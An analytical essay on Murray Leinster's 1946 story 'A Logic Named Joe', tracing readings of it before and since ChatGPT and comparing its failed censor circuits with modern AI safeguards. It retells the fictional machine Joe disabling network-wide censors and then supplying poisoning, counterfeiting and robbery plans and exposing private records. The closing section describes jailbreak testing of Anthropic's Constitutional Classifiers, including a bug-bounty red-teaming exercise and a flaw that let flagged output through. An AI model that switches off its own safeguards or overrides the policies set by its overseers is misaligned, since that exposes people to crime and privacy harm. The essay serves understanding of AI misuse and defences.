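# Murray Leinster's "A Logic Named Joe" as a parable of AI misuse and failed safeguards

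## The 1946 story and how its safeguards fail

*A Logic Named Joe*, by Murray Leinster, is a comic science fiction story about a household computer that switches off its network's censorship and answers any question anyone types. It appeared in the March 1946 issue of the American magazine *Astounding Science Fiction* under the author's real name, Will F. Jenkins. Jenkins was a Virginian who had no schooling beyond the eighth grade and sold some 1,800 stories as Leinster and under other names. Encyclopedia Virginia's *Will F. Jenkins (1896–1975)* also records two patents, both for a film-projection system.

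Readers long valued the story as a forecast of home computers and the internet. Since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, some have read it as an early picture of AI that will help anyone do anything. How well the story supports this reading depends on details that short summaries omit. Encyclopedia Virginia, for instance, accurately describes a machine that starts to retrieve too much information and so compromises security and privacy, but it doesn't mention who disables the safeguard or why.

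### Logics, the tank and the censor circuits

The narrator repairs machines called logics for the Logics Company. The story names him only as Ducky, an old girlfriend's nickname for him. A logic looks like a television set with keys in place of dials. The owner types a request, and relays in "the tank" connect the logic to what the owner asked for, such as a broadcast, a video call to a friend, the weather forecast or a share price. (Relays are electrical switches used in telephone equipment and early computers, as the Computer History Museum notes in its account of the story.) The tank is a large building that holds every known fact, on "data plates", and every telecast ever recorded. It is linked to all the other tanks in the country. Logics also do sums, keep accounts and give advice on chemistry, physics and love.

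All this depends on the Carson Circuit, which can select any one of a practically unlimited number of other circuits. The company first used it in business machines, added a screen for speed, and was surprised to find that it had made logics. Ducky remarks that people are still finding out what logics can do. This sets up the plot, in which Joe uses only abilities that every logic on the network already has.

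The censor circuits are the main safeguard in the story. When someone types a forbidden question, a censor block should come on and the screen should read "Public Policy Forbids This Service." Ducky says that without the blocks children would ask about things they are too young to know, and he hints at other reasons. The blocks apparently also sort by audience, because late in the story the children of one household watch a film that only anthropology professors and postgraduate medical students should be able to see. Leinster never explains how a circuit recognises a forbidden question. When the circuits fail, Ducky calls the tank and tells the technicians there to check them, so they seem to sit at the centre and serve every logic at once, which means that anything able to interfere with the tank can remove the protection for everyone.

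### How Joe gets rid of the censors

Joe comes off the assembly line on the third of August with a flaw too small for precision gauges to measure, and it makes him an individual. He still passes the factory's regular tests. Ducky guesses that Joe either did not yet know he was different or reasoned that the company would scrap him if he showed it. The text leaves this open. The second guess would make Joe a deceiver from the start, which is hard to reconcile with the end of the story, where the network reveals his address to the first person who asks the right question.

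The company installs Joe in the Korlanovitch family's flat on a Saturday night. On Sunday the family goes out for a drive and leaves him on. As Ducky reconstructs it, Joe starts exploring the tank around two in the afternoon, closing relays unasked, whereas an ordinary logic closes them only to fetch what a user has requested. He blocks all the censor circuits and sets up the relays so that any logic can combine facts from across the data plates into a working plan. He also announces on every screen that logics now offer "directive" as well as "consultive" service, and that anyone who wants to do something but doesn't know how should ask.

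The announcement causes much of the harm, because people who sit down at a logic to call home or grumble to a friend see the offer first and think of a question to suit it. Monday's morning news reports Sunday's events in full, which draws in more people.

Joe's changes last only while he is running. When the father comes home on Sunday evening and turns him off, the relays snap back and the offers vanish from every screen. On Monday the children turn him on again and the offers return, but nobody connects the two events.

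Ducky insists that Joe is not vicious, unlike the ambitious robots of other stories, which decide that humanity is inefficient and must go. Joe only wants to "work right". He finds that logics can do things nobody has thought to ask for, and he arranges for people to ask. He bypasses the censors because they hamper the service he thinks logics should give humanity. On this view, a method for poisoning someone differs only in degree from a cube root, since both are answers to questions.

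Ducky's word alone is weak evidence of Joe's motive, and he admits that he pieced the events together afterwards and imagined parts of them. But Joe's conduct supports his account. Joe goes on showing the Korlanovitch children their cartoons while he runs the entire network. He helps cooks and bank robbers alike, takes nothing for himself, and doesn't try to stop the family from switching him off. The Computer History Museum calls his condition a simple malfunction, which is a fair description of the cause but understates the result, because Joe reorganises a country's information system to fit his own idea of good service.

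### What people ask

The first forbidden question is a joke. One of the maintenance men, who has seen the announcement while calling his wife, predicts complaints if a customer asks how to get rid of his own wife and the censors block the question. Somebody suggests trying it, so he types it in. The screen displays a question about her hair colour, then a method of poisoning and a statement that no court can convict him. It also states that the logics service discovered the poison's effect itself and that no human experiment has established it. The men take the answer as correct, because a logic can no more make a mistake than any other computing machine.

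Requests for money follow the same pattern. A fourteen-year-old whose father has refused him cash asks how to make a lot of it quickly, and gets the design of the most efficient counterfeiting device yet known. Ducky explains that this took no special knowledge, because all the data was already in the tank and the logic "simply integrated the facts". The police catch the boy three days later, and can tell his notes from real ones only because he tinkered with a printer that already worked. A bank president asks in jest how to rob his own bank, reads a brief and explicit answer, and shouts for the police. Over the next twenty-four hours there are fifty-four more robberies than usual, some of which nobody ever explains.

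Many of the answers do good, or at least no harm. A drunk who wants to hide his drinking from his wife learns of a cheap way to sober up, patents it and grows rich. An industrial researcher asks about a vacuum-tube design problem his laboratory has worked on for thirty years, and the logic solves it as readily as it tells someone else how to serve leftover soup. These cases matter to the story's argument because Joe's single service, running on the same relays, allows both the good and the bad uses.

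The personal-information episode starts with a question Joe cannot answer. On Monday morning Laurine, the old girlfriend, who has had four husbands and was acquitted of shooting one of them, asks the logic in her hotel room how to find Ducky. His home logic is unlisted, and no data plate holds the codes of unlisted logics, because people change them so often. Joe can switch off a censor, but here there is no record to release, so he seeks the information from the public. Logics all over town begin asking people to type their names, then display what the tank holds on each person as a demonstration of a new "secretarial service."

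Ducky's wife tries to call the butcher and instead sees her age, her charge accounts, her husband's wages and arrests, and the three weeks when she left him. He assures her that the tank must release such things only to a person's own logic, but she has already typed in the neighbours' names and read about their marriages, their real ages and their calls to the police. She demands that he put a stop to it, then hurries off to look up one more woman before he can. When Ducky types his own name, a question appears on the screen about whether he was ever called Ducky. He answers yes and sees into Laurine's bedroom.

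The requests that frighten Ducky most, in hindsight, come from people who want to impose their plans on everyone else. One man asks how to bring about his preferred system of society at once, without asking whether it would work, and gets his answer. A retired preacher who wants to cure the human race of lust learns how to build a transmitter that would do it. He is stopped only because he doesn't think to ask the logic how to pay for it, and the public learns of his plan when he tries to raise funds. Another group looks for a way to make humanity abandon its cities, and a gang of self-styled "Superior Men" asks what weapons would let them take over. None of these schemes succeeds before Joe is removed.

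In each of these episodes, Joe has removed the safeguard before the user sits down, and it invites the user to ask. Nobody disguises a request, pleads a special reason or looks for a loophole. The man in Maintenance types his question in plain words and expects a refusal, and the bank president is joking too.

### The technicians, and how Ducky finds Joe

When Ducky gets through to the tank on Monday, a weary technician tells him that the exposure of everyone's secrets is "a very light matter". His team has just cut off all the data plates with information on high explosives and is now trying to shut the relays to any plate that might give advice on murder. Demand for counterfeiting instructions is rising by the minute. Other circuits are moving credit from bank to bank, and he hopes people will stay busy with one another's secrets long enough for his team to reach those circuits.

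The technicians are removing knowledge one subject at a time, whereas the censor circuits would have blocked questions. The work is slow, and it is harder because the logics combine facts to compose answers, which is how they produced the counterfeiting device. To stop the logics from helping with a crime, the technicians must remove anything that could contribute to it, however innocent. The technician acknowledges this when he speaks of plates that "just barely might" help a murderer. By the time of the call, his team has closed off one subject completely.

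Ducky tells the technician to shut down the tank. The technician answers that the tank has for years done the computing for every business office. It also distributes ninety-four per cent of telecast programmes, carries all personal calls, supplies the news, weather and plane schedules, and records every business agreement. "Logics *are* civilization," he says, and without them people would have to return to a way of life they have forgotten how to run. The tank can be switched off, but nobody dares to do it. Nor does anyone know that turning off one machine in one flat would be enough, as the father did by chance the evening before.

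Ducky works out the cause while driving around in a company van to hide from Laurine. He considers asking the service for help but decides against it, because it would only give him a foolproof way to kill her. Then he realizes that nothing in the tank can start relays closing by itself and only logics do that, so a logic must be behind the service. He stops at a restaurant with a coin-operated machine and asks whether a logic could be modified to join in long-term planning beyond human brains. The screen displays the answer that it could, through a microscopic change that present gauges could not detect. The change could come about only through an extremely improbable accident, which has happened once. He asks how to get the result of that accident, and the screen shows him the Korlanovitch address.

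Ducky sweats as he types, afraid that whatever is behind the service will grow suspicious. But logics cannot lie, and Joe has never given them a reason to hold anything back, so the openness that made the service dangerous also exposes its source. Ducky is the only person in the story who words a question to a logic so that it hides his purpose.

At the flat he tells the children that their set is about to break down, connects a spare and carries Joe away. The announcements stop. He reports the machine as smashed, pays for it and puts it in his cellar, because the company would salvage the parts and might build the flaw into another logic. His caution also means that nobody else ever learns what happened, and the factory keeps the gauges that failed to detect the flaw.

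Ducky believes he saved civilization by turning Joe off, and he sometimes thinks of taking an axe to him, but he hasn't done it. Joe could make him a couple of million dollars and tell him how an old man might stop being old. Ducky agrees that the general public could not have that second secret, since the young need room. He has seen what happens when everyone can ask anything, but he would still like to ask one question himself. The story ends mid-thought, on the word "maybe".

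### Terms for present AI

Comparing the story with present AI requires six terms. A *large language model* is an AI system, such as the kind behind ChatGPT, that learns from vast amounts of text to produce text. A *refusal* is a model's trained response of declining certain requests. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), which describes OpenAI's move towards safe partial answers, calls the older all-or-nothing refusal boundary brittle. An *output filter* is a separate system that checks a model's answer and blocks it if it looks harmful. A *jailbreak* is a user's input that gets a model to give an answer its safeguards should have prevented, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that new ones keep appearing. *Misuse* is harm done by a person who uses a working AI system for a bad end. *Misalignment* is a system's pursuit of aims its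 makers did not intend. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) distinguish misuse from misalignment by whether the user or the AI is the adversary, and they accept that one incident can involve both.

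## Readings before ChatGPT, 1946 to 2022

Readers of *Astounding* voted *A Logic Named Joe* the best story in its issue. The magazine polled them every month and printed the rankings without reasons, so the result shows that the story was popular in 1946, but not whether anyone cared about the censor circuits or just liked the jokes about wives.

### Reprints and radio

Early editors seem to have valued "A Logic Named Joe" as comedy. After appearing in Leinster's collection *Sidewise in Time* (1950), it was reprinted in *Science-Fiction Carnival* (1953), an anthology of humorous stories that Bantam reissued in paperback in 1957. The bibliographic site Author Wars also lists it in a 1965 anthology, *Modern Masterpieces of Science Fiction*. The 1984 collection *Machines That Think* grouped it by subject instead, with other stories about robots and computers.

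Radio brought the story to people who never bought the magazines. NBC's science fiction series *Dimension X* broadcast a half-hour version on Saturday 1 July 1950, according to both Encyclopedia Virginia and the episode log in OTRR's *Dimension X*. The live performance started thirty seconds late because the newsroom had to report that American troops were moving into Korea. A second NBC series, *X Minus One*, aired a version on 28 December 1955, according to the publisher's description of Audible's *X Minus One*. That description, written for modern buyers, raises the possibility that people shouldn't put some questions to a machine that can answer anything.

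The 1950 radio adaptation kept the safeguard. Jonathan Sherwood's undated introduction to the recording, *Dimension X*, describes a central hub that does not let logics pass on harmful information, such as how to kill a neighbour's dog. Joe gets round this "safety feature" and spreads the workaround to every other logic. Eleven weeks before that broadcast, the same series had adapted Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands*, in which robots built to protect people from harm end up forbidding them almost everything. Regular listeners therefore heard about a machine that refuses too much and then one that refuses nothing, though no reader from the period is known to have compared the two.

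### Leinster's own summary

In a 1951 summary of the story for a proposed television series, Leinster wrote that the machine wants to be useful but "hasn't discrimination". He was using the word in its older sense of good judgement, the ability to tell similar cases apart.

This is the earliest known statement of what might be called the undiscriminating-helper reading, in which Joe means well and gives people what they ask for, but causes harm because he does not distinguish the requests he should grant from those he should refuse. Ducky says something similar in the story, but the summary is Leinster's own account of what is wrong with his machine, written some seventy years before ChatGPT appeared.

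It also shifts the emphasis from the safeguard to the machine. In the story the censor circuits discriminate on behalf of every logic, and once Joe has blocked them nothing else on the network can. A reader who starts from the circuits will see a broken safeguard that should be repaired or better protected, while one who starts from the 1951 phrase will think the trouble lies in the machine, which needed a guard only because it had no judgement of its own. These diagnoses are compatible but call for different remedies.

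The phrase is a little too kind to Joe. He switches off the censors on purpose, so he can evidently tell permitted questions from forbidden ones, but he has no sense that the difference matters. Leinster may have simplified because he was trying to sell a series, and an eager and rather foolish machine is easier to build a series around than one that overrules public policy on principle.

### Praise for prediction

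For the next half-century most published comment on the story was about subjects other than misuse and failed safeguards. In November 1982 Isaac Asimov helped to edit an anthology of the best stories of 1946 and wrote an introduction to this one, in which he admitted to envy. He thought that few old stories get things right, but that a reader who changed "logics" to "home computers" and adjusted a few other words would believe that Leinster had "some sort of pipeline into the 1980's". Home computers were new in the shops in 1982 and few of them were connected to anything, so Asimov was mainly impressed that Leinster had foreseen a computer in the home.

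Recognition for predicting the network came later. In *The Oddball, the Whacky, and the Prophetic in Short SF*, a column for *The Magazine of Fantasy & Science Fiction*, Dave Truesdale (2007) quotes Asimov's introduction at length and wonders what Asimov would have written had he seen the whole internet. Truesdale opens the column by arguing that science fiction has never seriously set out to predict the future and that the public was wrong to judge it by its predictions. He then makes an exception for Leinster and ranks the story among the top three or four predictive short stories ever written.

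The plot summary in Truesdale's column is close to the 1951 one. Joe "goes overboard in attempting to help" his household, then extends the help to every logic, with results that depend on what people ask. The computer becomes more or less self-aware and starts answering questions about murder and bank robbery. Truesdale doesn't mention that logics had a censor meant to stop this. He finds the story's "real beauty" in the accuracy of the hardware and the network.

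The same column retells an episode that bears more directly on the safeguards than anything Truesdale writes about Joe. In March 1944 *Astounding* published *Deadline*, Cleve Cartmill's story describing how to make an atomic bomb. Government agents questioned the editor, John W. Campbell, who pointed out that Cartmill had merely put together information already in public journals. Joe's logics produce a counterfeiting device in the same way, from facts already in the tank. Truesdale does not connect the two stories, and the resemblance doesn't prove that Leinster had Cartmill in mind. But two years before it printed Leinster's story, *Astounding* had already shown that keeping individual facts secret gives little protection once someone combines the public ones.

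Steven H Silver was less enthusiastic in his 2012 review of a 2005 collection of Leinster's work. He found the story's society badly dated, especially in its treatment of women, and judged that without its forecast of the internet, readers would consider it enjoyable but dated, not important. He mentions the crime wave and calls the story a warning as well as a problem for its hero to solve. But his verdict holds only if the forecast is the main thing the story offers. The story also raises the question of who should be able to ask a machine for what. That question has aged much better than Ducky's opinion of women, but Silver discusses it in only half a sentence.

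Readings like this were common, and one appears even on LessWrong, a forum where the dangers of AI are a regular subject. An undated comment there, in *Failing to predict at all things like home computers*, credits Leinster with predicting networked home computers, a search engine like Google and an AI that emerges by accident, but it omits the censors. The reply that follows is about whether pulp fiction counts as futurism.

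Mark Bernstein, a hypertext developer who wrote about the story in 2010, also listed what Leinster got right, but several of his entries concern people. They include that children will ask their computers about sex, that adults will ask about fraud, and that the adults will become hysterical when they learn what the children want to know. His last entry is that wanting to serve mankind is nice, but serving it takes "a very deep understanding of social systems". This restates Leinster's 1951 diagnosis more precisely, since it specifies that the discrimination Joe needs to refuse the right requests would require knowing what people do with answers.

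Bernstein also complained that scholars of the web habitually cite *As We May Think*, a 1945 magazine article by the engineer and wartime research chief Vannevar Bush, and neglect Leinster's story, whose prediction he considered more astonishing. He attributed the neglect to politics, arguing that hypertext research began in the radical 1960s but matured in the Reagan years, when Bush was a more respectable founder to cite.

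### A fable of temptation

A plainer explanation for the neglect is that the story had no known direct influence on the development of computers. The historian Eric Swedin and the computer scientist David Ferro looked for such influence and found none. By contrast, some of the people who went on to build hypertext had read Bush's article. Leinster's story only resembles later technology, so it would be a mistake to treat his censor circuits as an ancestor of the filters that engineers later built.

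Of the readings from before ChatGPT, Swedin and Ferro's gives the safeguard the most weight. It appeared as *Murray Leinster and "A Logic Named Joe"* (2011), a chapter in the essay collection *Science Fiction and Computing*. A companion essay on the influences behind the story, *Rebooting "A Logic Named Joe"* (2011), came out in another volume from the same publisher.

Swedin and Ferro read the story as a fable of temptation. The censor circuits keep temptation away from people, and when Joe removes them he puts it in front of everyone with a screen. Swedin and Ferro connect this to Leinster's government work during the Second World War and to his Catholicism. He served in the Office of War Information, the agency that managed official news and propaganda. He had seen from the inside how a state decides what its citizens should hear, and may have found a notice reading "Public Policy Forbids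 This Service" less sinister than later readers do. Catholic moral teaching tells believers to resist sin and also to avoid the "near occasion" of it, meaning the people, places and things likely to lead them into it. A censor block works on the same principle, because it acts before the person has the answer and must decide whether to use it.

Biography can make a reading plausible without proving it, and Ducky's stated reason for the blocks is simply to protect children. The plot supports the reading better. Most of the people who cause trouble had no criminal plans until they saw the offer, and the bank president and the man in Maintenance were only joking. Laurine's part also fits, since the service brings her face to face with a former boyfriend who is now married. The ending fits as well, because Ducky, who knows better than anyone what Joe can do, keeps him in the cellar and thinks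 about asking for one thing.

The temptation reading works less well for the zealots. The preacher who wants to abolish lust and the gang of "Superior Men" already had their aims and lacked a method. The censor would have kept that method from them without changing their consciences. The reading also has little to do with the harmless requests, such as those of the drunk and the industrial researcher.

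Even so, Swedin and Ferro's account includes a cause of harm that the undiscriminating-helper reading leaves out. If Joe's poor judgement were the only problem, the harm would depend only on what people already wanted. In their account, the offer itself creates wishes that people did not have when they sat down. A block on the poisoning question would therefore protect the husband as well as the wife, since it would keep him from becoming a murderer because of a joke.

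### Censorship, filtering and too much information

A few readers noticed the story's safeguard without having a theory of the story. Robert Wilfred Franson reread it in March 2001, after a friend reminded him of it, and listed the features it describes to rebut the claim that science fiction had failed to foresee the personal computer. Alongside stock quotes and video calls, he listed automatic censorship of adult content for children and, separately, automatic censorship of "criminally-slanted queries". Separating the two was perceptive, because hiding a film from a child requires knowing who is watching, while blocking a criminal question requires judging what the question is for.

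Further down the list, Franson notes that a desktop machine in the story can modify or "infect" the central software. This is how Joe defeats the censors, so the list contains both the safeguard and the way around it, but does not connect them. Franson was counting inventions and would have given a censor one line whether or not it worked.

An essay from the Computer History Museum connects Joe's override of the censor circuits to the debates of its own day over software that shields children from web pages and governments that block sites. The essay puts the number of internet users at a little over a billion, so it must be much older than ChatGPT. It observes that no single body controls the internet the way the tank's operators control their network. The parallel with web filtering fits the blocks that restrict material by audience, but it is weaker for murder and counterfeiting, because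 a web filter keeps people away from pages that somebody has already written, while Joe's logics compose new answers.

The best-known popular account, Charlie Jane Anders's *The 1946 Story That Predicted How Crazy the Internet Could Get* (io9, 2016), has the same gap. Anders explained that Joe has no plan to exterminate humanity and becomes dangerous by "giving us too much information". This was a useful correction, because as late as 1998 *Kirkus Reviews* had called the story "the first computer-paranoia yarn", which suggests a hostile machine, and Joe isn't hostile. Her phrase "forbidden knowledge" implies that somebody had forbidden it, but she doesn't say who, or how the prohibition failed. "Too much information" also makes the problem one of quantity, although the poison in the first answer was unknown to any human being until the logics worked it out.

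Anders was writing about the internet, as nearly everyone was. Two days earlier, the subtitle of an article in *The Register* had called Leinster's disaster "the internet you know and love". In *internet and infidelity response to a logic named joe* (2016), a student on the digital storytelling course ds106 took logics for a search engine with "a hint of artificial intelligence thrown in" and was struck by how they enable people's bad habits. The radio blog post *Friday's Favorite OTR* (2014) distinguished the network from machine intelligence. It treated the network as a forecast that had come true, but expressed the hope that the real internet would never learn to think for itself and "helpfully answer questions about planning the perfect murder".

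Sherwood develops that distinction furthest. His introduction mentions a society still arguing over who won an election, so it was probably written after 2020, but it could date from before or after ChatGPT's release. He notes that the internet gave everyone access to almost any known information without causing the panic in the story. He worries instead about AI that finds connections no human would think of, and invents an example in which an undetectable poison can be made with only a microwave, some hot chocolate and a piece of styrofoam. Once people know that such recipes might exist, he suggests, a wife could begin to suspect a husband who brings her lukewarm hot chocolate.

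## Readings since ChatGPT, 2022 to 2026

Few readings of the story are known from the years since ChatGPT's release, and most are not about misuse. James Davis Nicoll, a book reviewer, discussed it in August 2023. Benedict Evans, a technology analyst and Leinster's grandson, opened an essay with it in May 2024. The science fiction writer Robert Silverberg wrote about it in the September–October 2024 issue of *Asimov's Science Fiction*. Author Wars lists his piece as a review but doesn't record what he argued. The other known readings are a forum post of uncertain date and some changes to an encyclopedia article.

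No known reader calls Joe's act a jailbreak or describes the censor circuits as guardrails, the usual word for limits that developers put on AI systems. The only known discussion of the story on LessWrong is still the exchange in *Failing to predict at all things like home computers*, which doesn't mention safeguards.

### Who removes the safeguards

Nicoll gives the safeguards more prominence than the others do. His column covers five classic stories in which machines take over everyday activities, and he lists Leinster's under research. He explains that the logic companies, "not being complete idiots", had installed safeguards to protect users and the people around them from dangerous information. Ducky is horrified to find them gone. Logics will now tell small children about sex, tell killers how to escape punishment, and tell Laurine, whom Nicoll calls a relentless stalker, where to find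 Ducky. Nicoll describes the machines as "all-too-helpful", which is close to Leinster's own complaint in 1951 that Joe "hasn't discrimination".

Nicoll doesn't explain how the safeguards came to be missing. He mentions Joe only in the title and has logics in general turn helpful. In his version, a household logic also fetches what it doesn't know from one of millions of others, whereas Leinster kept the facts in the tank. This matters for the safeguards, because knowledge scattered over millions of machines would leave no central point where a censor could operate or where Joe could disable it. Ducky was hidden from Laurine because the tank had no record of his address, not because of a censor. Still, Nicoll credits the story with foreseeing internet stalking, and so takes Laurine more seriously than Ducky does in his jokes about her.

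Another story in the same column is closer to a jailbreak. In Dian Girard's "Eat, Drink, and Be Merry" (1974), a household computer enforces a woman's diet while her husband and sons eat what they like. The programmers have foreseen every trick she tries until she finds a loophole. She has to outwit a safeguard that works, which nobody in Leinster's story has to do.

A post about Leinster's story on the forum Scanalyst seems to describe a user who outwits the censor. It lists what the story contained in 1946, including authorities who censor queries, an "(insufferably) clever youth" who gets around the censorship, and a risk to civilisation from rogue information systems. The post's author and date are uncertain. It mentions neither ChatGPT nor any other AI product, so it may be older than the other readings here.

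Joe overrides the censor circuits himself, so the story contains nothing like the jailbreak that the post's mention of a youth implies. The only clever youth at a keyboard is the fourteen-year-old counterfeiter, who asks a plain question after Joe has already removed the block. The phrase might be a joke about Joe, who is fresh from the factory, but anyone who hasn't read the story will picture a teenager. That reader would then try to make the censor better at recognising forbidden questions, when it actually needs protection from a machine on the network that can switch it off.

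According to the same post, the 1950 radio version replaced the story's ambiguous ending with a tidy one. People who know only the broadcast therefore miss Ducky's temptation to turn Joe back on, which is some of the best evidence for Swedin and Ferro's reading of the story as a fable of temptation.

### Whether users can trust the answers

Nicoll thought the story showed its age because logics seem to be mechanical and their users can trust what they are told. He was writing about the internet and named no AI system, but the second remark is also relevant to language models, which sometimes guess when they don't know the answer.

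How well Nicoll's remark holds depends on how often a model guesses instead of declining to answer. Suppose two models each answer 60 questions out of 100 correctly. The first guesses wrongly on 60 per cent of the remaining 40 and declines to answer the others. It therefore gives 24 wrong answers, and about 71 per cent of its answers are right. The second guesses wrongly on only 5 per cent of the remaining 40, which gives two wrong answers, so about 97 per cent of its answers are right. The remark would hold well against the first model but only weakly against the second.

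Much of Leinster's plot depends on the machines giving reliable answers. The men in Maintenance believe a poison will work though no human being has tested it, and Ducky finds Joe because the screen gives him the correct address. A machine that guessed might have sent him to another family's flat while the robberies went on.

Unreliable answers also give some protection against misuse, since a poisoner who can't trust the recipe has reason to hesitate. But the protection is weakest where the user can easily check the result, as the young counterfeiter could by seeing whether his printer worked and asking again if it didn't. A wrong answer can also injure the person who follows it, or a bystander. And as developers teach models to admit ignorance, the remaining answers deserve more trust, including any harmful ones that get past the safeguards. A model can be good at admitting ignorance but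 poor at refusing harmful requests, or the reverse.

### Joe and general intelligence

Benedict Evans retells the story in a few sentences in *Ways to think about AGI* and mentions the safeguards only in passing. In his retelling, Joe begins to give helpful answers to any request, such as how to make an undetectable poison or rob a bank, and people panic about their censorship circuits until they work out what to unplug. Evans doesn't mention that Joe disabled the circuits. He then moves on to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software with something like the human ability to reason, plan and understand.

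Evans points out that earlier waves of excitement about thinking machines ended in disappointment. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years. By 2024 some experts thought large language models might grow into AGI, while others thought further breakthroughs were necessary. Evans argues that neither side could know, because nobody has a theory of general intelligence or of why the models work so well. He contrasts this with the Apollo programme, whose engineers knew how far away the Moon was and could calculate the thrust they needed, whereas people can see AI progressing but don't know how far it has to go.

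Evans distrusts attempts to reason around this gap. Defining AGI as a being far cleverer than people and able to escape any control assumes the danger from the start. Surveying uncertain experts averages their uncertainty without adding knowledge. For all anyone knows, AGI, if it arrives, might be a hundred times cleverer than a person or no cleverer than a dog.

He treats misuse as a more ordinary worry, separate from whether a machine might want to control or destroy humanity. Governments will use AI for face recognition, people will make deepfakes, and others will abuse the technology or blunder with it, as they have with every earlier technology.

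He also doesn't think a ban would work, even if the most worried researchers are right. The methods are public in principle, openly released models are spreading, and the scarce, expensive chips of 2024 will be everywhere within a decade or so. By default, he expects AI to become more software and more automation, with more pain and more scandals, but he expects life to go on. He cites Britain's Post Office scandal, in which faulty accounting software led to the prosecution of innocent branch managers, to show that software can ruin lives without being intelligent. He prefers this view of AI but doesn't claim to have proved it.

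Evans uses Joe to show how long people have wondered about intelligent machines, rather than to ask what went wrong and how to prevent it, and he ends close to reassurance. The story fits awkwardly into his categories, which separate abuse by people from the question of AGI. The poison and the bank robbery are cases of abuse. Joe belongs in the AGI category because he is a mind that appears by accident, much as the researchers Evans describes fear that AGI could emerge unplanned from current work. In the story, a machine acting on its own removes the protection and people then do the harm, so someone who studied either worry alone would miss how the disaster happens.

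The argument against a ban also rules out the story's happy ending, because Ducky only has to unplug one machine, while nobody can unplug every copy of an openly released model. Evans asks readers to imagine a discovery that let anyone build a nuclear bomb in a garage from household materials, and implies that trying to prevent it would be futile. He is writing about AGI, but the example also fits Joe's service rather well, since it makes dangerous instructions available in every home. His prediction that life will go on is least convincing in this case, and he offers no remedy for it.

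Since 2024, it has also become harder to assume, as Evans did by default, that AI will turn out to be "more software". James Yu (2026), in *Science Fiction Predictions of AI*, takes it for granted that widely used chatbots led within a few years to agents that discover new mathematical results. This doesn't refute Evans, who allowed that the models might go further.

### "Misalignment" in the encyclopedia

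Wikipedia's article on the story now uses the vocabulary of AI safety. In April 2024 its introduction called the story noteworthy as a prediction of "massively networked personal computers and their drawbacks". The current introduction credits the story with predicting the personal computer, the internet, artificial intelligence and misalignment.

The volunteer editors who made this change chose the new label themselves and cite no reader who had found misalignment in the story. They quote four critics, all writing before ChatGPT: Asimov (1982), *Kirkus Reviews* (1998), Truesdale (2007) and Silver (2012). The three who praised the story's foresight were thinking of home computers or the internet.

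The label is defensible because the Logics Company built its machines to answer permitted questions, and Joe pursues a larger idea of service that nobody gave him. But it omits the people who use his answers to rob banks, whereas the vaguer "drawbacks" could include both. The plot summary in both versions of the article states that Joe disables the filtering, but the introduction does not mention it. Both versions also attribute "ambition" to Joe, although Ducky explicitly contrasts him with the ambitious robots of other stories.

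### Prediction or description

The editors' verb, "predicting", is open to a more general objection. Yu agrees with the novelist Ursula Le Guin that "Science fiction is not predictive; it is descriptive." He is more interested in how a story imagines people living under some future circumstance than in whether the author extrapolated correctly. He doesn't blame much of science fiction for failing to foresee how engineers would build AI. Even in 2017, it was far from obvious that the transformer, the neural network design introduced that year, would lead to systems that billions of people use.

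This is a strong objection to lists of Leinster's successes. The lists seldom include his misses, such as Joe getting his mind from a manufacturing flaw, whereas language models get their abilities from training on text. They also rely on hindsight. A reader replying to the forum post on Leinster recalls thinking that the hand-held networked computers were the least realistic thing in *The Mote in God's Eye*, a 1974 novel by Larry Niven and Jerry Pournelle. A reader in 1946 would have been no better at telling which of Leinster's inventions to prepare for.

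Yu still ranks works of fiction by how well they match the AI that people built. He scores each from zero to five on fifteen features, which cover how AI is created, what it can do and how it reaches the public. Ted Chiang's novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010) comes first, for its account of the work of teaching, maintaining and selling AI. In Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966), which comes fourth, two people grade a computer's jokes so that it can learn what is funny. Yu sees this as a machine learning from human judgments, and perhaps even telling its newest judge what she wants to hear. The scene does resemble present training methods, but a reader has to know those methods to notice. Likewise, a reader has to know about misalignment to recognize it in Leinster's 1946 story.

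The five highest-ranked works all score zero for research discovery. Leinster's logics repeatedly make discoveries, including the untested poison and the vacuum-tube design, and in this respect they are closer to the AI of 2026 than the machines in those five works are. But none of Yu's fifteen features concerns refusals, safeguards or misuse, so a story would gain no points for describing exactly how a safeguard fails.

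Le Guin's distinction therefore weakens the case for Leinster as a prophet more than it weakens the story as a parable. A reader can accept it fully and still ask the kind of question Yu prefers, such as who would use a machine that answered anything, and for what. In Leinster's story, a man asks about murder as a joke, and a wife horrified to see her own secrets on the screen looks up the neighbours before she complains. Readers can judge whether people would behave this way without deciding whether Leinster foresaw anything.

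## How the comparison stands against AI systems of 2022 to 2026

There is no known reader's comparison of the story with present AI systems, so one has to be made from Leinster's text and published tests of those systems. Some parts of the comparison hold up much better than others.

### Getting past the filter

In a jailbreak, a user tries to get past a working safeguard, whereas Joe removes the safeguard before anyone asks a question. Published jailbreak tests measure how well a filter blocks such attempts, so they don't show how well the developer has protected the filter from being removed.

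Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published tests of a defence against jailbreaks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two filters around Claude, one that checks the user's question and one that checks the answer. As Claude writes, the output filter estimates at each new word or part of a word how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and it cuts the answer off if the estimate gets too high. The team trained both filters on examples that a language model had generated from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden subjects. One list permits explanations of high-school chemistry but forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals.

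Anthropic then offered up to $15,000 for breaking an early version with a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably gets detailed answers to almost every forbidden question in a field. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of their 113 reports showed the model answering all ten with even half the detail of an unguarded model. But the filters were far too strict for daily use, refusing about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic.

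One report looked like a complete success at first. The team then found that a programming error had let through a short stretch of text after the output filter had correctly flagged it. This is closer to the story than a jailbreak is, because Joe never has to fool a censor circuit.

The researchers tested a more practical version of the filters on thousands of automatically generated jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons, of kinds not included in the filters' training data. Claude refused more than 95 per cent of them with the filters, compared with 14 per cent without. The filters increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, and more for chemistry questions. They also increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent.

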